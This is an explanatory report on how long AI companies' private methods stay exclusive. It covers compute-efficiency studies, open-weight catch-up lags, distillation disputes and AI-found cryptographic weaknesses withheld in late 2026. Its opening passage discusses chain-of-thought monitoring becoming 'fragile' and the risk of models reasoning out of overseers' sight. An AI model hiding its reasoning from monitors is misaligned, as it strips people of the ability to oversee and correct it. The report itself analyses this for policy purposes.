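This would probably take away little of a company's advantage, since the same depth can come from loops or from extra layers. A sudden jump in depth would still be revealing. Redwood estimates that even doubling the depth equals years of growth at the usual rate, so Pachocki's assurance that Astra was within a factor of two of GPT-4 was less reassuring than it sounded.

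Pachocki wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting", since rivals who believed that hidden reasoning had made Astra better might rush to copy it. That is a fair objection to vague leaks, but also a reason to publish accurate figures. The single ratio in his own post probably calmed some fears.

He also said that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring chains of thought and would share more about Astra's architecture later. But he called such monitoring "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Astra*) and said that the reasons did not depend on changes in architecture. OpenAI added monitoring to all external uses of Astra that involve tools. According to Gizmodo, the company also promised not to accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit", but did not specify the limit.

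## How much advantage private AI methods give, and how fast rivals catch up

A leading model combines many techniques, some public and some private. Some researchers have tried to estimate the combined value of a company's private techniques by comparing models that used the same amount of computing power, or *compute*. Others count how many months rivals take to match a leading model's scores. Neither approach measures how long a single method stays secret.

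### How much compute explains

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They estimated each model's training compute by multiplying its number of weights by the number of tokens in its training text, and then by six. They then fitted this equation:

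$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10}(\text{compute}) + \text{period} + \text{developer} + \text{model}$$

Here *y* is the score as a fraction, corrected for lucky guesses. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. The last four terms on the right divide up the credit for the score:

| Term | What it captures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | The effect of more training | Ten times the compute raises a score of 50% to 69% |
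| Period | Progress that all developers share | Models were 7.5 times as efficient in the last period (from July 2024) as in the first (to September 2023) |
| Developer | Advantages that a company's models have in common | From 2.3 times (DeepSeek) to about 60 times (Microsoft and Nvidia) as efficient as small developers' models |
| Model | Everything else about a particular model | A 41-fold spread in efficiency between the 90th and 10th percentiles, after allowing for developer and period |

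The efficiency figures come from comparing each term with the effect of compute. Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the left side, and moving from the first period to the last adds 0.69. The newer models therefore did as well as older ones would have with about 7.5 times as much compute (10<sup>0.69/0.79</sup>).

Compute explains most of the performance of the strongest models. Its share was 77% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best of the last. The study summarises this as 80–90%. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2, which alone would have added 2.9 to the left side of the equation. Shared progress and OpenAI's advantage over Meta together added another 1.0. The actual improvement was only 2.5 because GPT-4.5 used its compute inefficiently compared with OpenAI's other models.

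Private methods may still matter a lot between rivals despite these figures, because almost any other advantage looks small next to a 5,000-fold difference in compute. If two companies train with equal compute at the same time, compute and shared progress explain none of the difference between their models. Using 5,000 times as much compute also takes a good deal of engineering knowledge, but the equation counts the resulting gains as an effect of compute.

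Efficiency mattered much more for small models. Among the main developers, the compute needed to score 15% on the test fell by a factor of 50, with shared progress and developers' own advantages contributing about equally. A company with good private methods may therefore gain more from selling cheap models than from having the strongest one.

### What a developer's advantage consists of

Across all 809 models, differences between developers explain about 14% of the variation in scores. The share reaches 34% in narrower sets of models, although the paper's introduction gives a range of 14–18%. Mertens and colleagues call this share "secret sauce", but their equation doesn't show whether any of it is secret. A developer with better data, more careful engineers or a strong model to learn from will also score higher for its compute.

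Microsoft's very high estimate probably owes much to its small Phi models, which were trained partly on text written by larger models. Microsoft has published papers about this approach. Phi's compute total leaves out the compute that went into the larger models, so Phi looks more efficient than the whole process was.

The estimates are weakest for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which do not publish the size of their leading models, so the study relied on outside guesses. It puts OpenAI's developer effect at about ten times the efficiency of a small developer, but the margin of error runs from a fifth to about 550 times. When the researchers left out the models with guessed figures, compute was still the largest contributor at the frontier.

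The developer term also stays fixed over the two and a half years, so it can't show how long an advantage lasted. If a company found a technique in early 2024 and everyone else had it a year later, the equation would probably attribute some of the benefit to that company's individual models and some to shared progress. Shared progress was also uneven. Nearly all of the 7.5-fold gain had appeared by the middle period, which began in October 2023, and the last period added nothing measurable.

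The 41-fold spread is a reason to doubt that a company's secrets guarantee good results. Models from the same developer are presumably built with much of the same private knowledge, yet they differ in efficiency almost as much as developers do. Some of this must come from specialisation, since a model built for programming may do poorly on a general test. On a mathematics test, the spread was 186-fold.

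The data end in March 2025, and the study leaves out ten reasoning models, including o1, because it lacked figures for the compute they used while answering. Including them in the analysis made progress at the frontier appear less dependent on scale. The main results therefore exclude the most valuable method that a leading company is known to have kept private in those years.

### How far behind open-weight models are

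The *catch-up lag* is the time between one developer reaching a level of performance and another matching it. Most published figures compare closed models with *open-weight models*, whose weights anyone can download.

For each major open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the day when a public closed model first scored at least as high on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it keeps growing until a better open-weight model appears. At release, the lag was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek's R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, which came out on 1 December 2026.

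In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months, using its own index of many tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives about 4.4 months, based on how long a person needs for the tasks that models can complete half the time. This task length was doubling every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lag means they could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models could.

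Lags are longer for some abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. The UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). General indexes may also overstate the abilities of models trained on the kinds of questions used in public tests.

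It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. Epoch AI measured an average of three months in October 2025, so by its count the lag has since widened slightly. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) instead found that catch-up time has halved with each new era of language models. It divides their history into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and measures how long open-weight models take to match the first closed model of each. By then the closed developers have usually released something better, so open-weight models can match the first model sooner without getting closer to the current leader. Three eras are also very few to infer a trend from.

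The size of a lead also depends on the score used to measure it. A model that gets 99.9% of answers right is less than one percentage point ahead of a model that gets 99%, but it makes a tenth as many errors. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, prove that if a score has an upper limit, the gap between a developer whose compute grows quickly and one whose compute grows slowly must eventually close. On a measure without a limit, such as task length, the lead can last forever. Counting the days a rival takes to match the leader's score partly avoids this problem, but once a test becomes easy for everyone, a matching score is weak evidence that the rival has caught up.

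### What insiders know

Companies also know things that do not appear in their released models' scores. *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI*, a May 2026 post by Buck and Anders on Redwood Research's blog, estimates the value of this knowledge. Buck compared a job at a leading AI company with a crystal ball that showed everything Buck would know some months later. Buck guessed that the two would be equally useful to someone trying to make AI safer if the crystal ball saw 2.5 months ahead. Company staff whom Buck asked gave a similar median answer.

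The figure is low partly because companies now release most models soon after training and testing them. Employees also learn mainly about their own company and wait for news of the others, as outsiders do. The most useful thing they know is how their company trains models to behave well. Buck and Anders rank new algorithms last because companies do not seem to have many important ones. They point out that open-weight models are not far behind, even though they are trained with less compute and worse data.

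They name some exceptions. People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which show how to divide compute between a larger model and more training text, before DeepMind published them. OpenAI was also secretive about reasoning training, though Buck has heard that the company wrongly assumed others knew about it.

A competitor would probably value inside knowledge quite differently from a safety researcher, because a technique that halves the cost of training might be worth a fortune to a rival and almost nothing to the researcher. Buck is also unusually well connected and already hears a lot of gossip from company staff, so most outsiders would learn more than he would by taking the job. An employee can also test ideas on the company's computers, which someone who only knew its secrets could not do.

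A few secrets lasted much longer than the overall figure of 2.5 months. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. Buck and Anders count ten months of secrecy for o1, starting from the first press reports rather than OpenAI's first results. They expect the insiders' advantage to grow if one company pulls far enough ahead to delay its releases.

They acknowledge a weakness in their argument from open-weight models. Developers probably trained many of these models on the outputs of closed ones, so the models can score close to the frontier even if their developers' own methods are well behind.

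### Why a catch-up lag is not the lifetime of a secret

Suppose a company discovers a training technique in January 2025 and releases a model that uses it in September. A rival matches the model's score in December but does not work out the technique until June 2026. The catch-up lag is three months from the release, and the exclusive period is 17 months from the discovery. The rival could have closed the gap with a different technique or with more compute. For example, if the secret technique made training twice as efficient, a rival with twice the compute could have matched the score without it.

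The lag can also last much longer than the secret, because knowing a method is not enough to use it. In May 2020, OpenAI described how it had built GPT-3. The first successful replication, Meta's OPT-175B, came out 23 months later, according to Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. EleutherAI had already tried to replicate GPT-3 and failed.

Rivals took almost two years to copy GPT-3, even though its method was already public. Rethink Priorities concluded that the main obstacle was the cost of compute, followed by a shortage of people with the right experience. It estimated that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, or $49 million including experiments and failed attempts. Meta spent less on its copy, about $1.7 million for the final run and $6 million in total, largely because newer chips were up to six times as efficient.

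Google and DeepMind had plenty of compute and expertise, but they were held back because they had not appreciated how useful a model like GPT-3 would be, or how predictably language models improve with scale. DeepMind produced a better model, Gopher, seven months after OpenAI's GPT-3 paper but did not announce it until December 2021. Someone judging by announcements alone would therefore have put the lag at 19 months.

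Rethink Priorities also guessed that if OpenAI had published nothing, another developer would have found either GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling laws behind them in about six months, with a 90% range of one to 18 months. That guess is less than a third of the 23-month lag, and it comes much closer to measuring how long OpenAI would have had the knowledge to itself.

Both closed and open-weight developers can have a model before they release it, so release dates don't show when either first reached a given level of ability. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the scores in his chart earlier with private models. If closed developers hold their models back for longer than open-weight developers do, the true gap in ability is wider than the gap between released models.

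### Distillation

Training a model on a rival's answers, known as distillation, can shorten the lag without revealing the rival's method. For example, a model without loops might learn to answer like one with recurrent depth, even if its developer doesn't know that the rival's model has loops. If the developer can also extract the rival model's chain of thought, its own model can imitate successful reasoning, but the developer still has to work out how to train a model to reason that well without a rival's reasoning to copy.

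Distillation is common and often legitimate. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that major companies routinely distil their own largest models into cheaper ones, as Google does for its Gemini Flash series, and that academics distil companies' models for research. The dispute is over developers that distil a competitor's models against its terms of use.

In early 2026 Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, as Fox News reported. The White House made a similar accusation in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The most detailed official account is an advisory issued on 8 September 2026 by the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency. It adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic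 named and says the six took billions of tokens in total, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They allegedly got around regional bans through resellers known as "transfer stations" and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers.

The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy. The amounts they report could affect the later stages of training. Anthropic's 16 million exchanges are 20 times the number of examples DeepSeek used to retrain its general model into R1. But billions of tokens are a tiny part of the text a model learns from. Even the small Nanbeige4.2-3B trained on 28 trillion, so the Chinese companies must still have known how to train a strong general model.

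Some of the advisory's details are also doubtful. It lists models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, according to Epoch AI. Claude 3.7, also on the list, came out a month after the original R1. DeepSeek could have used some of these models for later versions, but not to match o1 in January 2025.

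The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which it released on 16 July 2026. By Raschka's count, Fable 5 had been public for only 37 days at that point. Data gathered in that time could have improved the last stages of training, but Moonshot must have done most of the work on K3 before then.

China's government denied the accusations. In *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), the spokesperson said the accusations had no factual or legal basis. The spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and said American companies had themselves disclosed distilling Chinese models on a large scale. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. On the same day, in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's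 Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026* (2026), Mao attributed China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation.

Calling distillation normal does not answer the charge of using fraudulent accounts. But the agencies have not published evidence showing how much of the Chinese models' performance came from distillation, so outsiders cannot tell how long the lag would be if these companies had to rely on their own methods.

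### What would measure the lifetime of a technique

To measure how long a technique stays exclusive, a researcher would need to know when the discoverer first got it to work and when a rival did, whether or not either released a model. Companies keep these dates private. The researcher would also need to know how the rival got the technique, because independent discovery, a departing employee and a published paper call for different precautions. To measure how much the technique helps, the discoverer could train two otherwise identical models, one with it and one without.

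Companies will not show each other these records, but they might show them to an independent auditor. Each company could deposit a dated description of a technique once the technique first works, and the auditor could compare the deposits. The auditor would still have to use judgement, because two companies may have versions of the same idea that differ in important details.

Registering techniques at discovery would also include those that stay secret, which histories leave out. Suppose an auditor follows ten techniques for two years. Six reach a rival, after six months on average, and four are still exclusive at the end. Someone who knew only about the six would conclude that a technique stays exclusive for six months on average. The auditor would count six losses of exclusivity in 11 years of exclusive use (three for the six techniques and eight for the other four), or about 0.55 per technique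 per year. If that rate is constant, a technique stays exclusive for about 22 months on average, with a median of about 15.

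## Cryptographic weaknesses found by AI in 2026 and withheld

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their models had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet, and that they would not publish the methods. They wanted to give everyone time to stop using the vulnerable systems, so the methods only need to stay secret until people have switched, whereas a company with a secret training technique wants to keep its advantage for as long as possible.

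### How the findings became public

In July 2026 Anthropic published two results from the model Claude Mythos Preview. One was an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme competing to become a US standard. The other concerned AES, the cipher that replaced DES. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green called the AES result a small increment in knowledge but thought HAWK's chances of becoming a standard were now very poor. Because HAWK was still a candidate, Anthropic could publish the attack without exposing many people.

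VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told government officials they were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics that could help break encryption. These conversations began in the summer and stayed secret for months.

Rumours spread for two weeks in November. Some people claimed on social media that AI had broken RSA. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that this was false. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on a newer kind of cryptography, and for two days these seemed to explain the rumours.

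Then, on 2 December, NSA (2026) advised everyone who runs or supplies US national security systems to speed up their move to *post-quantum cryptography*, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. NSA and two other US offices said that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting cryptography now in use, but that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the advice that night. Matishak and Martin (2026) wrote in *Feds* that it was unclear whether the agencies meant Anthropic's papers.

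On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had "separately found" other weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and that the government's announcement referred to these. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

### The published lattice results

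Anthropic's four papers are about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two new US standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on lattice problems that seem to be hard even for quantum computers. One paper describes a faster way for a quantum computer to attack them. The other three support the security of lattice cryptography.

The attack is nowhere near practical. Anthropic showed the papers in advance to a new panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which estimated that the attack would take far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> (about 10<sup>301</sup>) operations even against the weakest versions of the standards. The panel found no new way for ordinary computers to break widely used lattice systems, and it told organisations to keep switching to lattice systems.

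| | Published lattice results | Withheld weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Found by | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Systems affected | The new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Reportedly a weaker version of elliptic-curve cryptography |
| Needs a quantum computer? | Yes | Reportedly not |
| Severity | No practical threat | Not public |
| Methods | Published on 30 November | Withheld |

### Which systems the withheld findings affect

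Anthropic and OpenAI said only that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and did not affect the post-quantum standards. Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026) relays a New York Times report of 7 December that gives more detail. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the companies had found a serious attack on *elliptic-curve cryptography*, which protects web browsing, banking and cryptocurrencies. One of them said the attack seemed to affect only a weaker version. The Times could not determine how severe the problem was.

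Elliptic-curve cryptography works much like Williamson's key exchange at GCHQ, but with points on a curve instead of powers of a number. It is easy to add a point to itself a secret number of times, but hard to work out that number from the result. The best attack in the open literature takes about 2<sup>128</sup> steps on a 256-bit curve and about 2<sup>192</sup> on a 384-bit curve. A new attack could therefore threaten only the smaller curves. For example, a hypothetical attack 2<sup>40</sup> times faster would take 2<sup>88</sup> steps on the smaller curve, which a rich government might manage, but 2<sup>152</sup> on the larger one, which nobody could.

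Some engineers had already tried to work out the answer from NSA's advice, which told operators to look for several algorithms, including most elliptic curves other than the large P-384 and P-521. On the day of the announcement, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) concluded in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Hurst (2026) objected in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and large RSA keys, so the list would have been the same with or without a new attack.

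Hurst was right that the list proved little, but the Times report makes Valsorda's conclusion more likely. No official source has confirmed which curves are affected. There is less reason to suspect RSA. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, told people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were at risk. That may have been caution, since NSA still accepts 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap.

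### Whether OpenAI had a hint

According to the Times report, Anthropic found the weakness in October and OpenAI "largely replicated" it in November. Anthropic's lead was therefore at most about two months, and possibly only a few days. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) dates Anthropic's knowledge to "at least October", which would allow a slightly longer lead.

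The companies' phrase "separately found" suggests independent discovery, while "replicated" could mean that OpenAI knew there was something to find. Both companies were reporting to the same officials, and an official could have hinted at this just by asking what OpenAI's models could do against elliptic curves. Public rumours were also circulating by the middle of November. "Largely" may mean that OpenAI found a less complete attack, or reached the same one by a different route. Unless the companies release their records, outsiders cannot tell how much OpenAI knew when it started.

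A discovery without any hint is quite plausible, because the July results were so cheap. The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* reports that Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK in 60 hours, after human experts had reviewed the scheme for over two years. The researcher supervising the model was not an expert in lattice cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* puts the cost of each July result at roughly $100,000. If the curve weakness was similarly cheap to find, any company with a good enough model could have found it by looking.

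Anthropic may not have been the first to find the weakness either. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that NSA already knew of the weakness in 2015, when it left 256-bit curves off its list of approved algorithms. NSA had kept quiet about differential cryptanalysis, so it might have kept this secret too. But NSA would have made the same choice if it had only wanted a larger margin of safety for top-secret information, so the omission is weak evidence that it knew.

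### The request to pause research

NSA asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to pause their AI research on cryptography, and all three did, according to two anonymous sources in *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story on Geo News. One source said Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October. Google's research stopped in November. However, VandeHei says it is unclear whether every company complied, and the Times reported that NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to limit the work to small teams that coordinate closely with the agency.

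The agency was also considering stricter rules that would require employees to have government security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, give NSA a first look at important findings, and make companies limit what their customers could do. These would be the tightest American limits on cryptography since the export controls of the 1990s. One official told the Times that NSA did not believe it had the legal authority to impose binding restrictions, so for now it depends on the companies' consent.

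NSA denied that it was "slowing down advances in technology" and described its work with the companies as collaboration. *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that on 8 December the agency still did not say whether it had asked for a pause.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government had "correctly" decided that it should determine how such work is done and who sees the results. The two companies were less accommodating in their joint statement, where they defended testing their models on cryptography and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

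The reported dates support Goldwasser. If they are right, Anthropic had already stopped by the time OpenAI found the weakness, so a pause at one company kept the method from its nearest rival for two months at most. A pause at all three leading American companies should keep a method secret for longer, but it has no effect on companies in China.

### How long the secret needs to last

Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several years to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. An executive order from June 2026 sets much later deadlines for federal agencies, which must convert key agreement in their most important systems by 2030, signatures in those systems by 2031 and everything else by 2035. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) mentions one earlier deadline, 1 January 2027, in NSA's rules for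 national security systems.

The estimated time until others find the weakness is much shorter than most of these periods. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese AI is 90 days behind American AI. The investor Nic Carter expects Chinese open-weight models to make the same discoveries six to nine months after American ones. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Carter in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* but guesses about twelve months.

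The survival formula gives a rough idea of what these guesses imply. Suppose that each is the median time until a hostile government has the method, counting from the middle of October 2026, and that the risk stays constant. I take each federal deadline to mean the beginning of the year:

| Deadline | Still safe if the median is 3 months | 7.5 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI, end of June 2027 | 14% | 46% | 61% |
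| Keys in important federal systems, 2030 | Under 1% | 3% | 11% |
| Signatures in important federal systems, 2031 | Under 1% | 1% | 5% |
| Remaining federal systems, 2035 | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

The risk probably won't stay constant, and may be low until a rival's models are good enough and then rise sharply. Anthropic made its finding with an unreleased model, whereas most published estimates of the Chinese lag compare released ones, so a rival may need longer than those estimates suggest. But even if the median time to rediscovery were three years, the chance of the secret lasting until 2035 would be only about 15%. Secrecy might last long enough for a migration that takes months, but is unlikely to last through the federal timetable.

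Much of the web is already safer than these dates imply. About 70% of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare uses ML-KEM, usually together with an older algorithm, so an attacker would have to break both to read it. The switch to new algorithms is less advanced for signatures, but they have the advantage that a forgery made with an old key is useless once computers stop trusting that key.

Messages that someone has already recorded are a harder problem, because changing systems now does not protect them. If an email sent over a weak curve in December 2026 has to stay private for five years, the method has to stay secret until the end of 2031. US officials worry that China could use the weakness to read encrypted data it has stolen over roughly the past 15 years. Every additional month of secrecy has some value for that data, regardless of when systems migrate.

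### The arguments for withholding and for disclosure

The post-quantum standards already provide a repair that anyone can install without understanding the attack, whereas people usually need to know what is wrong with software before they can repair it. Publishing the attack would help attackers far more than it would help most users, and would invite other mathematicians to make it more efficient. Ollie Whitehouse, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said there was no current concern about criminals using it and that it would "continue to be the domain of national security". That could change if the details became public.

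Secrecy also has drawbacks for defenders. Independent cryptographers can't check how serious the weakness is, or whether the larger curves and RSA keys that NSA allows as stopgaps are unaffected. An organisation that can't replace everything at once has to guess what to replace first. Vague warnings also cause alarm. Bitcoin, which depends on elliptic curves, fell sharply in price, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes an official reassuring people that they didn't have to hoard food.

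The case for pausing the research is weaker than the case for withholding a method. The best argument for a pause is that thieves can't steal an attack that a company hasn't found, and VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work. But a thief who got into Anthropic might take the model and use it to look for the same weaknesses. Mowshowitz makes a similar point, and estimates that a pause would gain between a few months and a year or two.

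During that time defenders learn nothing about what else is vulnerable. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not, and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Carter adds that adversaries who found weaknesses first would be unlikely to report them. A pause could also exclude skilled people, since American AI companies employ many foreign experts. One of Reuters' sources said that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own results if the government classified that work.

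Altman pointed out that it is hard for a policy to separate attack from defence, because researchers designing a new cipher have to look for attacks on it, and those attacks may also work on older ciphers. A complete ban on finding attacks would slow the development of replacements. Having small teams work with NSA, as the agency reportedly requested, would avoid some of this delay, but outside academics would be unable to check the results.

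### What the warning told adversaries

By the second week of December, even a government that had never thought of using AI against elliptic curves had good reason to try. It could learn from the official statements that a weakness existed, that it was mathematical and not a programming mistake, that two companies' models had found it, and that the post-quantum standards were safe. Press reports added the type of cryptography and the claim that an attack would not need a quantum computer. Like OpenAI's announcement of o1, the warning showed rivals that there was something worth looking for.

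Officials probably could not have avoided this. Few organisations would have brought forward an expensive migration by several years without a reason, and an unexplained warning would have prompted the same guessing. Valsorda drew his conclusion from a list of algorithms in less than a day. He also took NSA's unchanged advice on ML-KEM and ML-DSA as a sign that the agency had no new concerns about them.

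They could still limit the damage by giving everybody the same instruction. Hurst notes that people can act without knowing which curves are weak, because the advice in every case is to adopt the new standards. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, cautions that an algorithm missing from NSA's approved list isn't necessarily insecure, since the agency usually recommends only one in each family. A long list like this helps an attacker less than naming a single curve would, but it is also less useful to someone deciding which old system to replace first.

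The warning also let more people into the secret. By early December, Cloudflare and British officials knew about the weakness, as did Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government. Some of these people probably knew only that it existed, but within a week sources were describing it to reporters.

### Two other races between OpenAI and Anthropic

In October 2026 both companies also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about a logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition involves up to three of the variables. Trying every setting takes about 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps. Much better methods exist, but under the hypothesis the exponent must always grow in proportion to *n*.

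*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that on 16 October an internal Claude model found, without human input, the core of an algorithm that beats this limit. OpenAI released its own refutation on 26 October but may have found it earlier, so if Anthropic was first, it had the result to itself for at most ten days. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Two companies with similar models can evidently reach a famous result at nearly the same time, which makes it more plausible that OpenAI found the curve weakness by itself.

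A dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, shows how hard it is to rule out that a hint led to a discovery. On 8 September OpenAI published a proof, found by about 10,000 AI agents in 88 hours, that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and says that OpenAI took up their method after hearing of their unpublished work. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies having seen that work.

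That denial leaves open whether OpenAI had heard about the work. Someone with thousands of agents may need only a rumour that an approach looks promising. OpenAI's agents did about a century of single-agent work in 88 hours, so a rumour could be tested quickly. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool during the previous two months. OpenAI says his prompts could not have influenced its model, but the episode suggests a new way for research to leak, since a researcher who uses a rival's AI has to tell it something about the work.

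Buckmaster and Alpöge kept their lead despite whatever OpenAI had heard. On 20 November they released a proof that needs no outside force, as Terence Tao (2026) describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*.

### The origin of NSA's curve seeds

Anthropic announced another finding about elliptic curves on 16 October, this one about their history rather than their strength. NSA had supplied the starting numbers, or *seeds*, for a set of curves in a US standard adopted in 2000. It never explained where the seeds came from, and some people suspected that it had chosen them to create a backdoor. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), an internal Claude model found in under half an hour that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock.

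Human searchers had tried phrases because an NSA employee recalled that the seeds came from a joke phrase, but this hint misled them. Valsorda, who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced Claude's result. The result makes a deliberate backdoor much less plausible. It does not show that the curves are strong, because a weakness in the mathematics would affect a curve regardless of how NSA picked it.

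Claude had recovered a fact, which differs from rediscovering a method in two ways. First, the seeds have only one true origin, while a method can have many versions. Anyone can check a proposed origin by running the generator and comparing its output with the published numbers. Second, someone who finds a method can use it on new problems, but the origin of these seeds is useful for little besides settling an argument about them.

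A fact can also be lost for good. Claude could succeed because the seeds were public and a clock has a limited number of possible readings. If the clock counts whole seconds, it has about 32 million readings in a year, and a computer can try them all. If NSA had rolled dice and thrown away its notes, no model could have recovered how it chose the numbers. A method, such as an attack on elliptic curves, depends on mathematics that anyone can study, so someone else could still find it after every record of it was destroyed.

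## Why methods are harder to protect than model weights or datasets

Security can prevent leaks, but it can't stop an outsider from rediscovering a method. Methods also leak more easily than most artifacts. An AI company can keep a model's weights, which fill an enormous file, on a few guarded servers. But the idea behind a training technique may fit into a short conversation, and the company has to explain it to everyone who works on the technique.

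### RAND's framework

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, describes what it would take to protect algorithmic insights, which are techniques or design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. It extends an earlier RAND study on model weights (2024), which drew on interviews with 32 experts.

For the newer study, 20 experts judged how feasible different kinds of theft would be and how well various defences would work. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten took part remotely. Most specialised in some branch of security. The participant list includes only one AI researcher and one AI safety specialist, so the panel probably knew more about espionage than about how much security rules slow down research.

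The study describes insights by six properties. Four affect how easily an insight leaks: its size and complexity, how many people need it for their work, where it exists, and how much outsiders can infer from the finished product. The other two affect how much a thief would want it: how well it transfers to other models, and its shelf life, or how long it gives its holder an advantage. Shelf life can end when somebody else discovers the insight or when a better technique replaces it, so an insight can become worthless while it is still exclusive.

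Valuable insights are not generally easier to protect than less valuable ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of attention, the central mechanism of the transformer and one of the most important ideas in AI. Workshop participants said such an idea could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

The study lists 44 routes by which an insight can leak, in nine categories that range from software flaws to bribery. Thirty-eight come from the earlier work on weights. The six new ones include former employees, friendly questions from strangers at conferences, and people who watch or listen to staff at work. A spy who overhears a meeting can't leave with a terabyte of weights, but may learn which technique improved the latest model. The experts worried most about leaks through people, especially employees who reveal something without realising it. They also thought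 even amateurs could exploit several routes, including former employees and badly configured systems.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave it to companies to judge how likely an outsider is to discover an insight independently.

### A method, a weights file and a dataset compared

| | Method | Model weights | Training dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | A few sentences to tens of thousands of lines of code | A terabyte or more for a leading model | Often many terabytes |
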